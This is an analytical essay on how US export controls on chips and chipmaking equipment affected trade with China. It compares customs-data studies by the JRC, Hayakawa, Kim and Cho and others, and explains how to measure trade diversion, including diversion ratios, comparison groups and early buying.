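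The test is unlikely to detect smuggling in small volumes. A few thousand AI processors could be very useful to a Chinese laboratory yet too few to notice in monthly totals for all chips, and customs codes do not distinguish them from ordinary processors.

### The controls as a tax

To compare the controls with tariffs, the study converts its estimates into export-tax equivalents. The conversion depends on the trade elasticity, written ε, which is the percentage by which trade falls when its cost rises by 1 per cent. If an export tax τ changes exports by ΔX/X = −ε × τ, then the tax that would have had the same effect as the control is

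τ = −(ΔX/X) ÷ ε

With an elasticity of 5, a common value in trade models, the 21.6 per cent fall in American chip exports corresponds to a tax of 21.6 ÷ 5, or 4.3 per cent. A rise in exports corresponds to a negative tax, or subsidy.

| Estimate | Change in exports | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chips, Poisson | −21.6% | 7.2% tax | 4.3% tax | 3.1% tax |
| US chips, logarithmic | −36.1% | 12.0% tax | 7.2% tax | 5.2% tax |
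| Third-country equipment, Poisson | +66.2% | 22.1% subsidy | 13.2% subsidy | 9.5% subsidy |
| Third-country equipment, logarithmic | +22.7% | 7.6% subsidy | 4.5% subsidy | 3.2% subsidy |

At the central elasticity, the equipment subsidy is 4.5 to 13.2 per cent. One sentence in the working paper gives 13 to 28 per cent, which does not match the paper's calculations.

The choice of elasticity matters more than this slip. In *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities*, Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar (2023) estimate an elasticity of about 0.76 in the short run and 2 in the long run, which is reached after seven to ten years. The JRC study covers less than two years after October 2022. At 0.76, the same fall in American chip exports corresponds to a tax of 28 per cent, and the equipment result to a subsidy of 87 per cent. The formula is also a straight-line approximation that works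 poorly for large changes. If the elasticity is 5 at every price, a cost reduction of just under 10 per cent raises exports by 66 per cent, but the formula gives 13.2 per cent.

The rules also work as a ban on some goods rather than a tax on all of them, so the 4.3 per cent figure averages AI processors that an American company may not ship with cheap chips that it may ship freely. Bonnet and colleagues add that licensing delays and uncertainty may affect companies differently from a price, and that the calculation holds all other prices and trade flows constant.

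### Whether American sales changed hands

For equipment, the study finds a large gain for other suppliers but no measurable American loss, so the diversion ratio, which divides the gain by the loss, is not meaningful. The $11.45 billion gain cannot simply be American revenue that went to Europe and Japan.

Some of the growth in third-country exports could still have replaced lost American sales. American companies may have sold fewer advanced machines and more of the ordinary machines that the rules allowed, with both in the same customs code. Or American exports might have grown as fast as everyone else's without the controls, in which case the loss is the growth they missed. As a rough comparison, the third-country coefficient is 0.508 and the American one is 0.174, which means that third-country exports rose about 40 per cent relative to American ones. If all suppliers' exports would otherwise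 have grown at the same rate, the controls caused this difference. American companies did lose market share in China in 2023 and 2024, while the EU's share rose.

Even without the controls, suppliers' sales would probably have grown at different rates, because they sell different machines. The study cites reports that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the world's most advanced lithography machines, received more Chinese orders for the DUV models it could still export. American companies sell practically no lithography scanners, so a Chinese factory that buys one from ASML is not replacing an American product. If much of the EU's 139 per cent increase came from lithography, that part was not trade diversion, although fear of further controls may well have prompted the orders. Bonnet and colleagues cannot tell from the customs codes how much of the increase was lithography.

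Chinese demand was growing quickly at the time. The country's equipment imports from all sources were nearly twice as high in December 2023 as a year earlier, which Bonnet and colleagues describe as a substantial expansion of demand beyond any reshuffling of suppliers. They also find that Chinese exports of the targeted goods fell, by 18 per cent for chips and 47 per cent for equipment. From this and figures on Chinese production, they infer that more of the output stayed in China. The regression behind the export estimates is simpler than the study's others and does not compare destinations, and its equipment result is only weakly significant. Still, the estimates are consistent with China building factories for its own market, which it might have done without any American controls.

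Another problem is that falling sales to the comparison countries raise the estimated effect. Equipment exports from the EU and the United States to the rest of the world began falling in the second half of 2022. In the invented example above, the EU's sales outside China fall from $100 million to $90 million. If they had stayed at $100 million, the estimated effect would be 50 per cent instead of 67 per cent, with the same sales to China.

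Industry figures show how large this effect could be. Equipment sales to China rose by 29 per cent in 2023 to $36.6 billion, according to SEMI (2024), the trade association for the chip supply chain. Sales to Taiwan fell by 27 per cent and to South Korea by 7 per cent, partly because memory makers had too much stock. SEMI's totals imply that total sales outside China fell by about 12 per cent. Sales to China therefore rose by about 47 per cent relative to sales elsewhere, and roughly a third of that relative increase came from the decline elsewhere. These figures include American machines and cover only one year, so they cannot replace the regression, but they do show that lower purchases by Taiwan and South Korea can account for a good part of an estimate of this kind.

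Those weaker orders may also have helped Chinese buyers by leaving toolmakers with machines to sell. There was little sign of a rush to buy early in 2023. SEMI (2023) reported that first-quarter equipment sales to China were 23 per cent lower than a year earlier, while sales to Taiwan were 42 per cent higher. The annual total implies that sales to China rose from $5.9 billion in the first quarter to an average of about $10 billion a quarter for the rest of the year. The JRC's monthly estimates show the same delayed increase.

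The timing of the jump suggests that Chinese factories may have bought machines early, before new export controls took effect. The Dutch government announced its own licence requirement for certain advanced chipmaking machines on 8 March 2023 and published the rule on 30 June. It took effect on 1 September, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). Minister Liesje Schreinemacher said that companies needed to know what to expect so that they had time to adapt. Japan's controls began in July. Chinese factories therefore had several months' warning that Dutch and Japanese machines would become harder to get, and the JRC's estimates jump in the middle of that period.

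Bonnet and colleagues give three reasons for the surge: the American restrictions, the reach of American rules over foreign companies, and fear of Dutch and Japanese controls. They think this fear also probably helps explain the large estimate for November 2023. Their regression cannot show how much each cause contributed. This matters because buying early moves sales forward from later years, while a lasting switch to new suppliers continues after buyers have filled their stocks. Bonnet and colleagues think the growing monthly effect may indicate a lasting change in suppliers, but the monthly estimates end after ten months and the trade data end in August 2024. Chinese equipment imports had already begun to ease during 2024.

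Bonnet and colleagues describe all their results as short-term. They say separating advanced from older chips would probably reveal large differences, and that judging the effect on China's technology would require data on patents, individual companies and production by node.

In May 2026 the Joint Research Centre released *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*, a shorter brief by the same researchers. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) report the same two main findings and conclude that unilateral controls "may redirect supply chains rather than constrain them". This conclusion is stronger than the estimates support. American chip exports fell, and other countries' chip exports did not measurably rise to replace them. Other countries sold much more equipment, but American equipment exports to China held up, so much of the increase looks like extra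 Chinese buying, some of it rushed.

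## Other studies of trade statistics

Other researchers had already studied the same events with customs data, and some of their results are almost the opposite of those from the Joint Research Centre (JRC). In January 2024 Hayakawa, an economist at Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, estimated that American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell by 63 per cent after October 2022, while the JRC found no measurable fall. He also found no general gain for other countries. Dutch equipment exports dropped and then jumped, while Japanese exports barely changed until a burst of early buying in 2023. A journal version of his paper appeared in May 2026.

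### Comparing suppliers to the same buyer

Hayakawa used monthly exports from 36 countries to 190 destinations between January 2018 and September 2023. The data cover 672 six-digit product codes for machinery and electrical goods that companies use in production. Four of these codes are for chips (processors, memory, amplifiers and other integrated circuits), and one, 848620, is for chipmaking equipment. He counted Hong Kong as part of China.

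He estimated separate effects on export value, the number of units, and the unit price (value divided by units). The unit price is a rough indicator of quality. If a toolmaker stops selling China its best machines and sells more of its cheap ones, the unit price falls even if the total value does not.

Unlike the JRC's main equation, Hayakawa's controls for any change in Chinese demand for a product in a given month. He could do this because he estimated a separate effect for each supplier country and used the remaining suppliers as the comparison.

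The drawback is that the suppliers used for comparison may gain from the controls. Suppose American and rival toolmakers each sell China 100 machines a month, and a control cuts American sales to 50 while the rivals' sales rise to 125. American sales have halved, but a regression of this kind would show a 60 per cent fall because it measures them relative to the rivals' sales. Hayakawa points out this bias and an opposite one, which is that the codes mix controlled and uncontrolled goods and so pull the estimates towards zero. When he gave Japan and the Netherlands separate terms in the regression, which takes them out of the comparison, the estimated fall in American equipment sales hardly changed.

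Like the JRC's second version, his regression uses logarithms and drops the months without trade. He lacked the computing capacity to run a Poisson regression on the full data, which would have had more than 300 million observations.

### American exports

The table converts Hayakawa's coefficients for October 2022 into percentages.

| American exports to China | Value | Unit price | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
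| Processors | −64% | −18% (not significant) | −56% |
| Memory | −35% | +54% | −58% |
| Amplifiers | −33% | −37% | +5% (not significant) |
| Other integrated circuits | −30% | −12% (not significant) | −21% (not significant) |
| Chipmaking equipment | −63% | −40% | −39% |

Hayakawa estimated the effects of the company listings separately, so these changes are relative to the period since the last listing. That period starts in June 2019 for chips, after Huawei's listing, and in January 2021 for equipment, after SMIC's. Some of the fall in processor exports came before the October 2022 rules. In his month-by-month estimates, the US shipped far more processors in 2019 and 2020 than in September 2022, and the further fall after that month came mainly from lower prices.

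After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the number of American processors going to Russia fell by almost 99 per cent and their unit price rose about fifteenfold, as one would expect from a near-ban. American processor exports to China fell by much less, which is consistent with a rule that covers only the most powerful models.

Huawei's listing had no significant effect on American processor exports to China. Hayakawa suggests that other phone makers, such as Apple and Xiaomi, bought more as Huawei bought less. SMIC's listing did not change the value of American equipment exports either, but the number of machines rose by 88 per cent and their unit price fell by 44 per cent. He reads this as a shift from expensive machines for advanced chips to cheaper ones for older chips, perhaps because Chinese factories expected further restrictions. If so, American toolmakers replaced their own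 lost sales with sales of cheaper machines. After October 2022 both the number and the price of machines fell.

### Memory chips from South Korea

Hayakawa found that South Korea's memory exports to China fell by 39 per cent after the United States extended the foreign direct product rule in 2020, although South Korea had looked well placed to gain from American losses in memory. They fell by a further 31 per cent after October 2022, for a combined fall of 58 per cent. Hayakawa writes that Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big Korean memory makers, stopped shipping to China in August 2020. A complete stop would have ended nearly all of the trade, so they presumably stopped shipping only to Huawei, the company that the rule targeted.

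American and Korean memory exports to China both fell relative to those of other suppliers. Hayakawa did not estimate which other countries' sales held up better.

Kim and Cho (2024), researchers at a Korean state institute, studied the same trade in more detail in *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*. They used Korean customs records from January 2018 to March 2024, with ten-digit product codes rather than Hayakawa's six-digit codes. They identified the control-list numbers that each American rule changed and matched them to Korean product codes. Their regression compared exports of matched products to China with exports of other products and exports to other destinations, before and after September 2020, October 2022 and October 2023.

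Korean chip exports to China as a whole fell by 13.7 per cent after October 2022. Neither of the other two dates had a significant effect on the total. For memory, the two studies agree closely on 2022 and have opposite signs for 2020:

| Korean memory exports to China | Hayakawa | Kim and Cho |
|---|---|---|
| Value after September 2020 | −39% | +33% |
| Further change in value after October 2022 | −31% | −32% |
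| Both changes together | −58% | −9% |
| Unit price after October 2022 | −28% | −35% |
| Quantity after October 2022 | −4% (not significant) | +1% (not significant) |

Kim and Cho write that their memory results align with Hayakawa's, but the results agree only for the second date. The disagreement about 2020 may come partly from Chinese demand, which Hayakawa's design controls for and Kim and Cho's does not. Korean memory sales could have grown after 2020, but more slowly than other suppliers' sales.

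They also report falls of 26 and 43 per cent for two groups of simpler components other than diodes and transistors. These figures are raw logarithmic coefficients, which come to 23 and 35 per cent when converted in the same way as the memory figure.

Kim and Cho could match products to rules only roughly. About 92 per cent of Korean chip exports to China have a control-list number, so the "controlled" group includes nearly all of them, and a number does not by itself mean that a sale to China needs a licence. Kim and Cho also found no Korean product codes for the two numbers that cover the advanced processors and computers at the centre of the October 2022 rules, so they used related items instead.

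Kim and Cho explain the 2022 drop by saying that Korean companies sold China about as many memory chips as before but moved to cheaper types to stay clear of the controls. The fall in unit price fits this. It is less clear why the controls would have had that effect, because the October 2022 licence requirement for chips applied to advanced processors, while the limits for memory applied to the factories that make it. High-bandwidth memory came under control only in December 2024, after their data end. Kim and Cho mention that a control on one product can reduce sales of a related one, and a data centre that cannot buy AI processors needs less of the expensive memory that goes with them. Memory prices also collapsed in 2022. The regression removes a price fall that was the same everywhere, but it would not remove any additional fall in China.

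### Taiwan and the downgraded Nvidia chips

The value of Taiwan's exports of "other" integrated circuits to China did not change significantly after either 2020 or 2022. After the 2020 rule, their unit price rose by 28 per cent. The estimated quantity fell, though not significantly, and Hayakawa thinks that a smaller supply pushed prices up enough to keep the total value steady. He suggests that Taiwanese companies can charge high prices even for less advanced chips, while memory makers face tougher competition.

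Hayakawa finds the clearest Taiwanese gain in graphics processors. After the United States restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 in August 2022, Taiwan's exports under the code he uses for these products rose by 26 per cent in value and 40 per cent in number. The rise in value is only weakly significant. He links it to the A800 and H800, less capable versions that Nvidia designed so that it could still sell legally in China.

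This is a poor example of trade diversion because an American company designed and sold the replacement. The code, 847330, also covers computer parts and accessories in general, not just graphics processors, and Kim and Cho's list of memory products includes a Korean code that begins with the same six digits.

### Dutch and Japanese machines, step by step

Hayakawa's results for Dutch equipment depend heavily on how he treats the spring of 2023. He began with one term for the months after SMIC's listing and another for the period after October 2022. Dutch equipment exports to China fell by 36 per cent after the listing. The Dutch coefficient for the period after October 2022 was −0.337, a further fall of about 29 per cent, but it was not statistically significant. Both coefficients for the value of Japanese exports were close to zero.

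Exports from both countries rose sharply in the second quarter of 2023, which suggested that this average did not hold for the whole period. Japan had published a draft of its own equipment controls on 31 March, and Hayakawa suspected that Chinese factories were buying before the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect. He therefore added a term for the months from April 2023. For Japan, this term ends in July, and a separate term covers August and September, when the Japanese controls were in force.

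The Dutch coefficient for October 2022 then became −0.947, a significant fall of 61 per cent, and the new term for April 2023 was +1.349. From April onwards both apply, so the level of Dutch exports in those months is their sum:

−0.947 + 1.349 = +0.402, and e^0.402 − 1 = 49 per cent

From April to August 2023, Dutch exports were about 49 per cent higher than before October 2022, relative to other suppliers. For Japan, the October 2022 coefficient is −0.198 (not significant) and the April term is +0.585. Together they give +0.388, an increase of about 47 per cent.

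| Equipment exports to China, compared with January 2021 to September 2022 | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to March 2023 | −61% | −18% (not significant) |
| April 2023 until the country's own controls | +49% | +47% |
| August and September 2023, Japan's controls in force | – | +10% |

Hayakawa does not give margins of error for these sums. The individual coefficients are imprecise, so the sums may not differ reliably from zero.

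The two Dutch estimates are consistent. Six months at −0.947 and five at +0.402 average −0.334, close to the first version's single coefficient of −0.337. In money terms, the spring surge made up for most of the winter shortfall. Assuming exports would otherwise have been the same each month, Dutch exports over the eleven months were about 11 per cent below their earlier level.

Hayakawa attributes the winter fall to the American rules. He notes that the unit price of Dutch machines dropped while their number did not, which suggests that the most advanced machines were missing, and he thinks Dutch machines contain more American technology than Japanese ones do. He attributes the spring rise to early buying. But some of the spring deliveries could have been machines that would otherwise have arrived in winter. Lithography machines are expensive and few, so a handful of delayed shipments can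 change a monthly total substantially.

His explanation of the spring prices is also open to doubt. The unit price of both countries' machines roughly doubled while their number did not change significantly, and he concludes that buyers paid more because they expected a shortage. But elsewhere in the paper he treats unit prices as a sign of quality, which would mean that Chinese factories were ordering more advanced machines before those machines became unavailable. That seems at least as likely.

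### What happened when Japan's own controls began

A later study, *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan* by Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi, extends the Japanese data to the end of 2023. It examines the 22 types of chipmaking machine that Japan put under control in July 2023. Exporters then needed a separate licence for each sale to China and most other countries, but could still sell to 42 countries under a general licence. The study compares exports of this equipment to China with exports to those 42 countries, and with exports of 27 other kinds of machine, from January 2021.

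Japanese equipment exports to China were 30 per cent higher after the American rules of October 2022, although this estimate is only weakly significant and is not significant in two checks. They rose by a further 21 per cent between the announcement of Japan's own controls and their start. From August 2023, with Japan's controls in force, exports were 75 per cent above the level that followed the American rules, and so about 128 per cent above the level before those rules.

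The restricted machines share a customs code with many that Japan did not restrict, and the government could still approve licences for the restricted ones. As in the JRC study, the estimated gain in China also partly reflects falling sales elsewhere, in this case mainly to Taiwan.

Chinese import records divide the equipment code into ten types of machine, which shows which imports grew. After Japan's controls began, China's imports of one kind of Japanese film-coating machine fell by 65 per cent, while imports of Japanese step-and-repeat aligners, a type of lithography machine, rose about fivefold. Hayakawa and colleagues think the aligners were probably older models outside the controls, useful for making the power chips in electric cars. Imports of Dutch projection lithography machines rose about sixfold after the Dutch rule took effect in September 2023, because ASML could keep shipping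 DUV machines until the end of that year. Both increases were in lithography, so neither replaced an American sale.

The same records cast doubt on the 63 per cent fall in American equipment sales. In the study's main estimate from Chinese imports, American sales fell by about 27 per cent after October 2022, which is not statistically significant. When the researchers allowed each supplier its own trend for each type of machine, the estimate became a significant rise of 43 per cent. The study covers a different period from Hayakawa's earlier paper and uses a different method, a Poisson regression on imports into China alone, but its result is closer to the JRC's than to that paper's.

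### Company listings before 2022

Two 2024 papers by Mitsuyo Ando, Hayakawa and Fukunari Kimura examine trade after the listings of Huawei and SMIC. As Hayakawa summarises them, *Supply Chain Decoupling* found that Japan's exports to China of advanced technology for smartphone production fell significantly after the foreign direct product rule reached Huawei's suppliers. But Japan's exports of chipmaking inputs rose significantly after SMIC's listing, although the researchers had expected a fall. *The Threat of Economic Deglobalization from Cold War 2.0* found that exports of American equipment did not change significantly after SMIC's listing and fell after October 2022.

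The increase after SMIC's listing is the best evidence in these papers that Japan gained sales. It agrees with Hayakawa's estimate that the number of Japanese machines going to China rose by about 46 per cent from January 2021, although their total value did not rise significantly. It is less clear that Japan took those sales from American companies, because American equipment exports did not fall in value in the same months. The Dutch exports that fell after the listing left a more obvious gap for Japan to fill, but ASML's machines do a different job from most Japanese ones.

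Another study of Japan's exports, covering January 2017 to December 2021, supports the Huawei result. *The impact of the strengthening of export controls on Japanese exports* (Hayakawa, Ito and colleagues, 2023) found no significant effect from Japan's own export controls, but exports of phones and other wireless equipment to China fell after the American rule of August 2020. Japan was a third-country supplier, but its firms lost sales of parts for Huawei phones when Huawei could no longer get chips, whether or not the parts needed a licence.

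Evidence of a gain across Asia is weaker. In *The Impact of Export Control on China's Semiconductor Import Trade*, Sun and Li (2024) studied China's imports of 100 chip products between 2017 and 2021 from its partners in the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade pact that includes Japan, South Korea and the South-East Asian countries but not Taiwan. Imports of the products under American control rose by about 11 per cent relative to others, significant only at the 10 per cent level. When they matched controlled products with similar uncontrolled ones, the estimate fell to 8 per cent with a margin of error several times as large, though they call the result robust.

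They also found that the gain was larger where American companies had invested more in the partner country. They attribute this to American chip companies producing abroad and shipping to China from there. Some of the apparent gain for Asian suppliers would then be American companies' sales recorded as another country's exports, as with Nvidia's Taiwanese chips.

### A single chemical with its own code

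Trade diversion is easier to see when controls cover a narrow category of goods. In 2019 Japan tightened its controls on three materials that South Korean chip factories used: hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans wafers), photoresist (the light-sensitive coating for lithography) and fluorinated polyimide (a plastic film). Makioka and Zhang, of Japan's Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry, found that Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell sharply, but its exports of the other two did not. South Korea shifted its purchases to places such as Belgium, the United States and Taiwan.

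Japanese producers sold more hydrogen fluoride to the United States in turn, and the controls did not reduce Japan's output of chip-related products. Suppliers and buyers partly swapped partners, as with the Korean customer in the two-supplier market. Hydrogen fluoride has its own six-digit customs code, so a change of supplier appears directly in the trade figures.

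## How displacement should be measured in trade data

Hayakawa estimated that American equipment sales to China fell by 63 per cent after October 2022, while Bonnet and colleagues found a statistically insignificant rise of 19 per cent. Both estimates come from customs records, but they use different comparisons, periods and units. Those choices largely determine how much of the lost American trade other suppliers appear to have replaced, and some are easier to defend than others.

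### The diversion ratio

The diversion ratio comes from merger control, where competition authorities ask what share of the customers who give up one merging company's product would turn to the other's. According to *The Diversion Story*, economists have used the term in two ways: for the share of customers leaving product A who switch to product B, and for B's extra sales as a fraction of A's lost sales. The two can differ when customers buy a different amount of B than they would have bought of A. Suppose 40 factories each give up one American etcher, and 15 of them each buy two slower Japanese ones instead. The ratio is 15/40, or 0.375, if it counts customers and 30/40, or 0.75, if it counts sales. Only the sales version measures one company's gains against another's losses, so it is the one to use for export controls.

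Both halves of the ratio are effects of the control, that is, differences between what suppliers sold and what they would have sold without it. If Y stands for actual sales and C for sales without the control (the counterfactual), the diversion ratio D is

D = (Y_others − C_others) ÷ (C_US − Y_US)

Suppose a control reduces US sales to China by 40 machines and increases other suppliers' sales by 30. The ratio of replacement sales to lost sales is 0.75, and China ends up 10 machines short. But Chinese factories may have bought 20 of the 30 early, ahead of an expected Japanese export control, and will buy 20 fewer later. Other suppliers' lasting gain is then 10 machines, and the lasting ratio is 0.25. The replacements may also be less productive. If each does half the work of an American machine, the 30 replacements do the work of 15, and China's shortfall is equivalent to 25 American machines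 instead of 10.

| Which of the 30 replacements count | Value in American machines | Diversion ratio | Chinese shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, at full usefulness | 30 | 0.75 | 10 |
| All, at half usefulness | 15 | 0.375 | 25 |
| Only the 10 not bought early, at full usefulness | 10 | 0.25 | 30 |
| Only the 10 not bought early, at half usefulness | 5 | 0.125 | 35 |

The ratio is also unstable when the loss is small. If other suppliers gained $6 billion and the American loss was $2 billion, give or take $1.5 billion, the ratio could be anything from 1.7 to 12. In such cases it is better to report gains and losses separately. *Leveraging US Commercial Adjustments* (2026), a simulation of the US tariff surcharges of February 2026, lists third-country gains, third-country losses and the net change in trade for each sector. In the simulation, textile exporters gain the most from diversion,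 but in most industries the gains are smaller than the loss of imports from the exporters that the tariffs hit.

*Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer 2021) shows how diversion ratios differ depending on whether customers leave because of a higher price, lower quality or the product's removal. An earlier version (Conlon and Mortimer 2019) treats small price rises and discontinued products as separate policy concerns. A small price rise mostly drives away the customers who care least which brand they buy and so switch easily. An export ban also hits factories with no good alternative, so a ratio estimated from ordinary price changes would probably be too high for a ban.

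Conlon and Mortimer also ran an experiment that resembled a ban. They removed six top-selling products from vending machines, singly or in pairs, and recorded what people bought instead. They found significant diversion to the remaining products, in amounts that differed between manufacturers. Because they chose when to remove each product, the removals were unrelated to changes in people's tastes. Nobody can run that experiment on chipmaking machines. The US government chose which machines to restrict partly because Chinese factories wanted them, and no one can observe what China would have bought without the controls.

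### Against its own past or against its rivals

Suppose an American, a Dutch and a Japanese company each sell China 10 machines a year. After the American company is put under export controls, it still sells 10, while the other two sell 20 each. The American company has lost nothing compared with its own past sales, but it has lost half compared with its rivals' sales.

Bonnet and colleagues compare American sales of targeted machines to China with American sales of the same machines elsewhere and of other goods to China. If those comparison sales stay flat, their method gives a loss of zero in this example. Hayakawa makes the same comparisons but also controls for Chinese demand for each product in each month. His method therefore measures how the American company did relative to other sellers, and it gives a loss of 50 per cent.

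The true loss depends on what the three companies would have sold without the control:

| Sales without the control (American, Dutch, Japanese) | What would have happened to Chinese demand | American loss | Rivals' gain | Diversion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | It doubles for every seller | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 16.7, 16.7, 16.7 | It grows by two-thirds for every seller | 6.7 | 6.7 | 1 |
| 10, 20, 20 | It grows only for machines that Americans do not make | 0 | 0 | undefined |

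The customs office sees 10, 20 and 20 in every row.

Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, prove a general result behind this problem. Difference-in-differences normally assumes that a policy leaves the comparison group alone. If it doesn't, and the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, the method gives

estimate = effect on the restricted group − effect on the comparison group

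If demand would have grown by two-thirds, the American company loses 6.7 machines and each rival gains 3.3, so the estimate is −6.7 − 3.3 = −10. If demand would have doubled, the American company loses 10 machines and the rivals gain none, so the estimate is again −10. Infinitely many pairs of effects produce the same estimate, so more data of the same kind would not show which pair is correct.

Mealli and Viviens address this problem by adding explicit assumptions. Two seem reasonable for the three sellers: the control did not reduce the rivals' sales, and the rivals together did not gain more machines than the American company lost. Call the American loss L and each rival's gain G. The estimate fixes L + G at 10. Since G is at least zero, L is at most 10, and since 2G is at most L, L is at least 6.7. This narrows the American loss considerably, but the diversion ratio, 2G/L, could still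 be anywhere between 0 and 1. The first assumption is also doubtful for Taiwan, where US rules on foreign-made goods probably cut exports.

A different problem arises if demand grows only for machines that Americans do not make. The control then has no effect on anyone, but the trends are not parallel because the sellers would have grown at different rates anyway. This is a real possibility for lithography machines.

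Minton and Mulligan (2024), in *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, work out how far a comparison between rivals can be from the true loss when a policy acts like a price rise on some of the goods in a market. The effect on the restricted goods is a weighted average of the gap between restricted and unrestricted goods and the effect of restricting every seller, where the weight on the second is the restricted goods' share of spending. Comparing an American company with its rivals therefore gives a figure close to its true loss if its market share is small, and exaggerates the loss more as that share grows. The United States supplies only a small part of China's imported chips but is one of three main sources of its chipmaking equipment, so the comparison is probably more accurate for chips.

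The choice of comparison explains part of the disagreement over American machines. Bonnet and colleagues' American coefficient (0.174) implies a 19 per cent rise on its own, but a 28 per cent fall relative to their coefficient for the other suppliers (0.508). The relative fall is close to Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi's main estimate from Chinese import records, a statistically insignificant fall of about 27 per cent.

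The rest of the distance to 63 per cent must come from other differences between the studies.

| | Bonnet and colleagues | Hayakawa |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison for American sales to China | American sales elsewhere and of other goods | The same, plus other countries' sales to China |
| Base period for equipment | January 2017 to the control | January 2021 to September 2022 |
| Last month of data | August 2024 | September 2023 |
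| Targeted equipment codes | 5 | 1 |
| Main method | Poisson | Logarithms |
| American equipment exports to China | +19% (not significant) | −63% |

The method is probably not the reason, because Bonnet and colleagues' logarithmic version also shows a small, insignificant rise. The base period may matter more. American equipment exports to China grew gradually until the second half of 2021 and then declined, so Hayakawa's base period includes the peak. Suppose a company sells 6 machines a month from 2017 to 2020, 12 a month from January 2021 to September 2022, and 9 a month after the control. That final rate is 25 per cent below the average for a base period starting in 2021, but 15 per cent above the average for one starting in 2017.

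### When a study starts and stops

Bonnet and colleagues' main estimate, which uses data to August 2024, is that third-country equipment exports rose by 66 per cent. Their monthly estimates average −0.01 over the first eight months of the control, so a study that ended in May 2023 would have found no trade diversion.

The data for South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan end before July 2024, so the "third countries" in July and August are the EU, Japan and Malaysia. Taiwan's falling exports therefore no longer lower the average in those two months.

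Early buying raises sales before a control and lowers them after it. Mealli and Viviens first assume, as in standard difference-in-differences, that a future policy does not affect sales before it begins. Chip factories violate this assumption when they buy early because they expect a control. Suppose they would normally buy 120 American machines a year but make 12 of the next year's purchases early. They buy 132 in the year before the control and 108 in the year after. A before-and-after comparison shows an 18 per cent fall, although the two-year total has not changed.

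Early buying from rival suppliers can look like trade diversion. If Chinese factories stocked up on Japanese and Dutch machines before those countries' 2023 controls took effect, a regression that includes only the dates of American controls would attribute those purchases to the American controls.

The two studies treat the rush to buy before a control takes effect differently. Bonnet and colleagues date each measure from the day it took effect, so their base period includes any rush before an American rule, and their result includes any rush before a Japanese or Dutch one. Hayakawa used a separate term for the months from April 2023, which separates the rush from the earlier months, but he had to choose the starting date. Customs offices also record shipments rather than orders, so rushed orders may not appear in the data until months later.

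Neither method shows how many purchases the rush took from later years. Measuring that requires data that continue until the factories have absorbed their extra machines and returned to ordinary buying. In the example with 40 lost machines, the total is 30 replacements if a study covers only the rush, but 30 − 20 = 10 if it also covers the later slump, with no separate adjustment needed for early buying. Since chipmaking machines work for many years, the slump could take a long time to appear. A machine bought early still gives China capacity sooner, so early buying can weaken a control even when the lasting diversion ratio is low.

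### Dollars, machines and percentages

A shipment's value is its unit price times the number of machines, so in logarithms the effect on value is the sum of the effects on price and quantity. Hayakawa's coefficients for American equipment after the SMIC listing are −0.576 for unit price and +0.633 for quantity, which sum to only +0.057 for value. Dollar values alone would not have shown the apparent move to cheaper machines.

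Trade values can also suggest diversion where there is none. For example, the Japanese company in the two-supplier market had no spare capacity, so the value of its sales rose only because it charged more.

Machine counts can also mislead, because a small cleaning tool and a lithography scanner each count as one. Hayakawa's monthly estimates for American equipment swing drastically in both price and quantity in the few months before October 2022, and he suggests that a jump in the number of machines pulled the price down. A batch of small, cheap tools could raise the count and lower the average price without changing what Chinese factories could make. Unit prices are an unreliable guide to quality, because they rise both when buyers choose better machines and when sellers charge more during a shortage.

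Logarithmic and Poisson regressions measure slightly different things. Suppose Dutch sales of one machine rise from $100 million to $200 million, while sales of another fall from $1 million to $0.5 million. A logarithmic regression averages the doubling and the halving and finds no change. A Poisson regression follows total sales, which rise from $101 million to $200.5 million, and finds an increase of 99 per cent. The logarithmic regression also drops months without sales, so if a ban stops a trade completely, the estimate covers only the trade that continued. The Poisson regression suits a diversion ratio better because the ratio divides one total by another, although a few very large customers can dominate the result.

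Either way, the coefficient is a percentage and the diversion ratio needs amounts. The step between them requires a counterfactual again. If β is the coefficient, the sales that would have happened without the control are

C = Y ÷ e^β

With a β of 0.508 and actual sales of 50 machines, sales without the controls (C) would have been about 30, so the gain is about 20 machines, or 66 per cent. Bonnet and colleagues apply that percentage to average annual sales before the controls and get $11.45 billion. If Chinese purchases from these suppliers would have grown by 30 per cent anyway, the gain is about $14.9 billion.

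### Comparison groups that the policy changes

When controls come in waves, goods already under control make a poor comparison for goods controlled later. Suppose chip sales to China are 100 in August, when their control begins, and fall by 10 each month after that. Machines come under control in October, and their sales never change. Between September and November chip sales fall from 90 to 70, so a comparison with chips would make the October control appear to have raised machine sales by 29 per cent.

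The estimator by Nagengast and Yotov, which Bonnet and colleagues use for their monthly results, avoids such comparisons. Moreau-Kastler (2025), in *Proportional Treatment Effects in Staggered Settings*, proposes a related approach for Poisson models that estimates a counterfactual and measures the effect as a proportion of it. But these methods account only for the treatment dates that the researcher enters. Bonnet and colleagues enter only the dates of American controls, so for machines controlled from October 2022, any effect of the Japanese rule of July 2023 is included in the estimated effect of the American one.

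The control may also change sales to the comparison countries. For example, a Japanese toolmaker with a full order book might sell 50 machines to China and 50 to South Korea. If it moves 10 from Korea to China, its sales to China grow by 20 per cent, but the ratio of its Chinese sales to its Korean sales grows by 50 per cent.

Using sales elsewhere as the comparison can also understate the change in sales to China. Fajgelbaum and colleagues estimate that other countries' exports responded to China's tariffs on American goods with an elasticity of 0.01 for sales to China and 0.29 for sales to the rest of the world. A 20 per cent tariff would therefore leave their sales to China almost unchanged and raise their sales elsewhere by about 5 per cent. A study that used sales elsewhere as the comparison would wrongly conclude that these countries had lost about 5 per cent of their Chinese sales.

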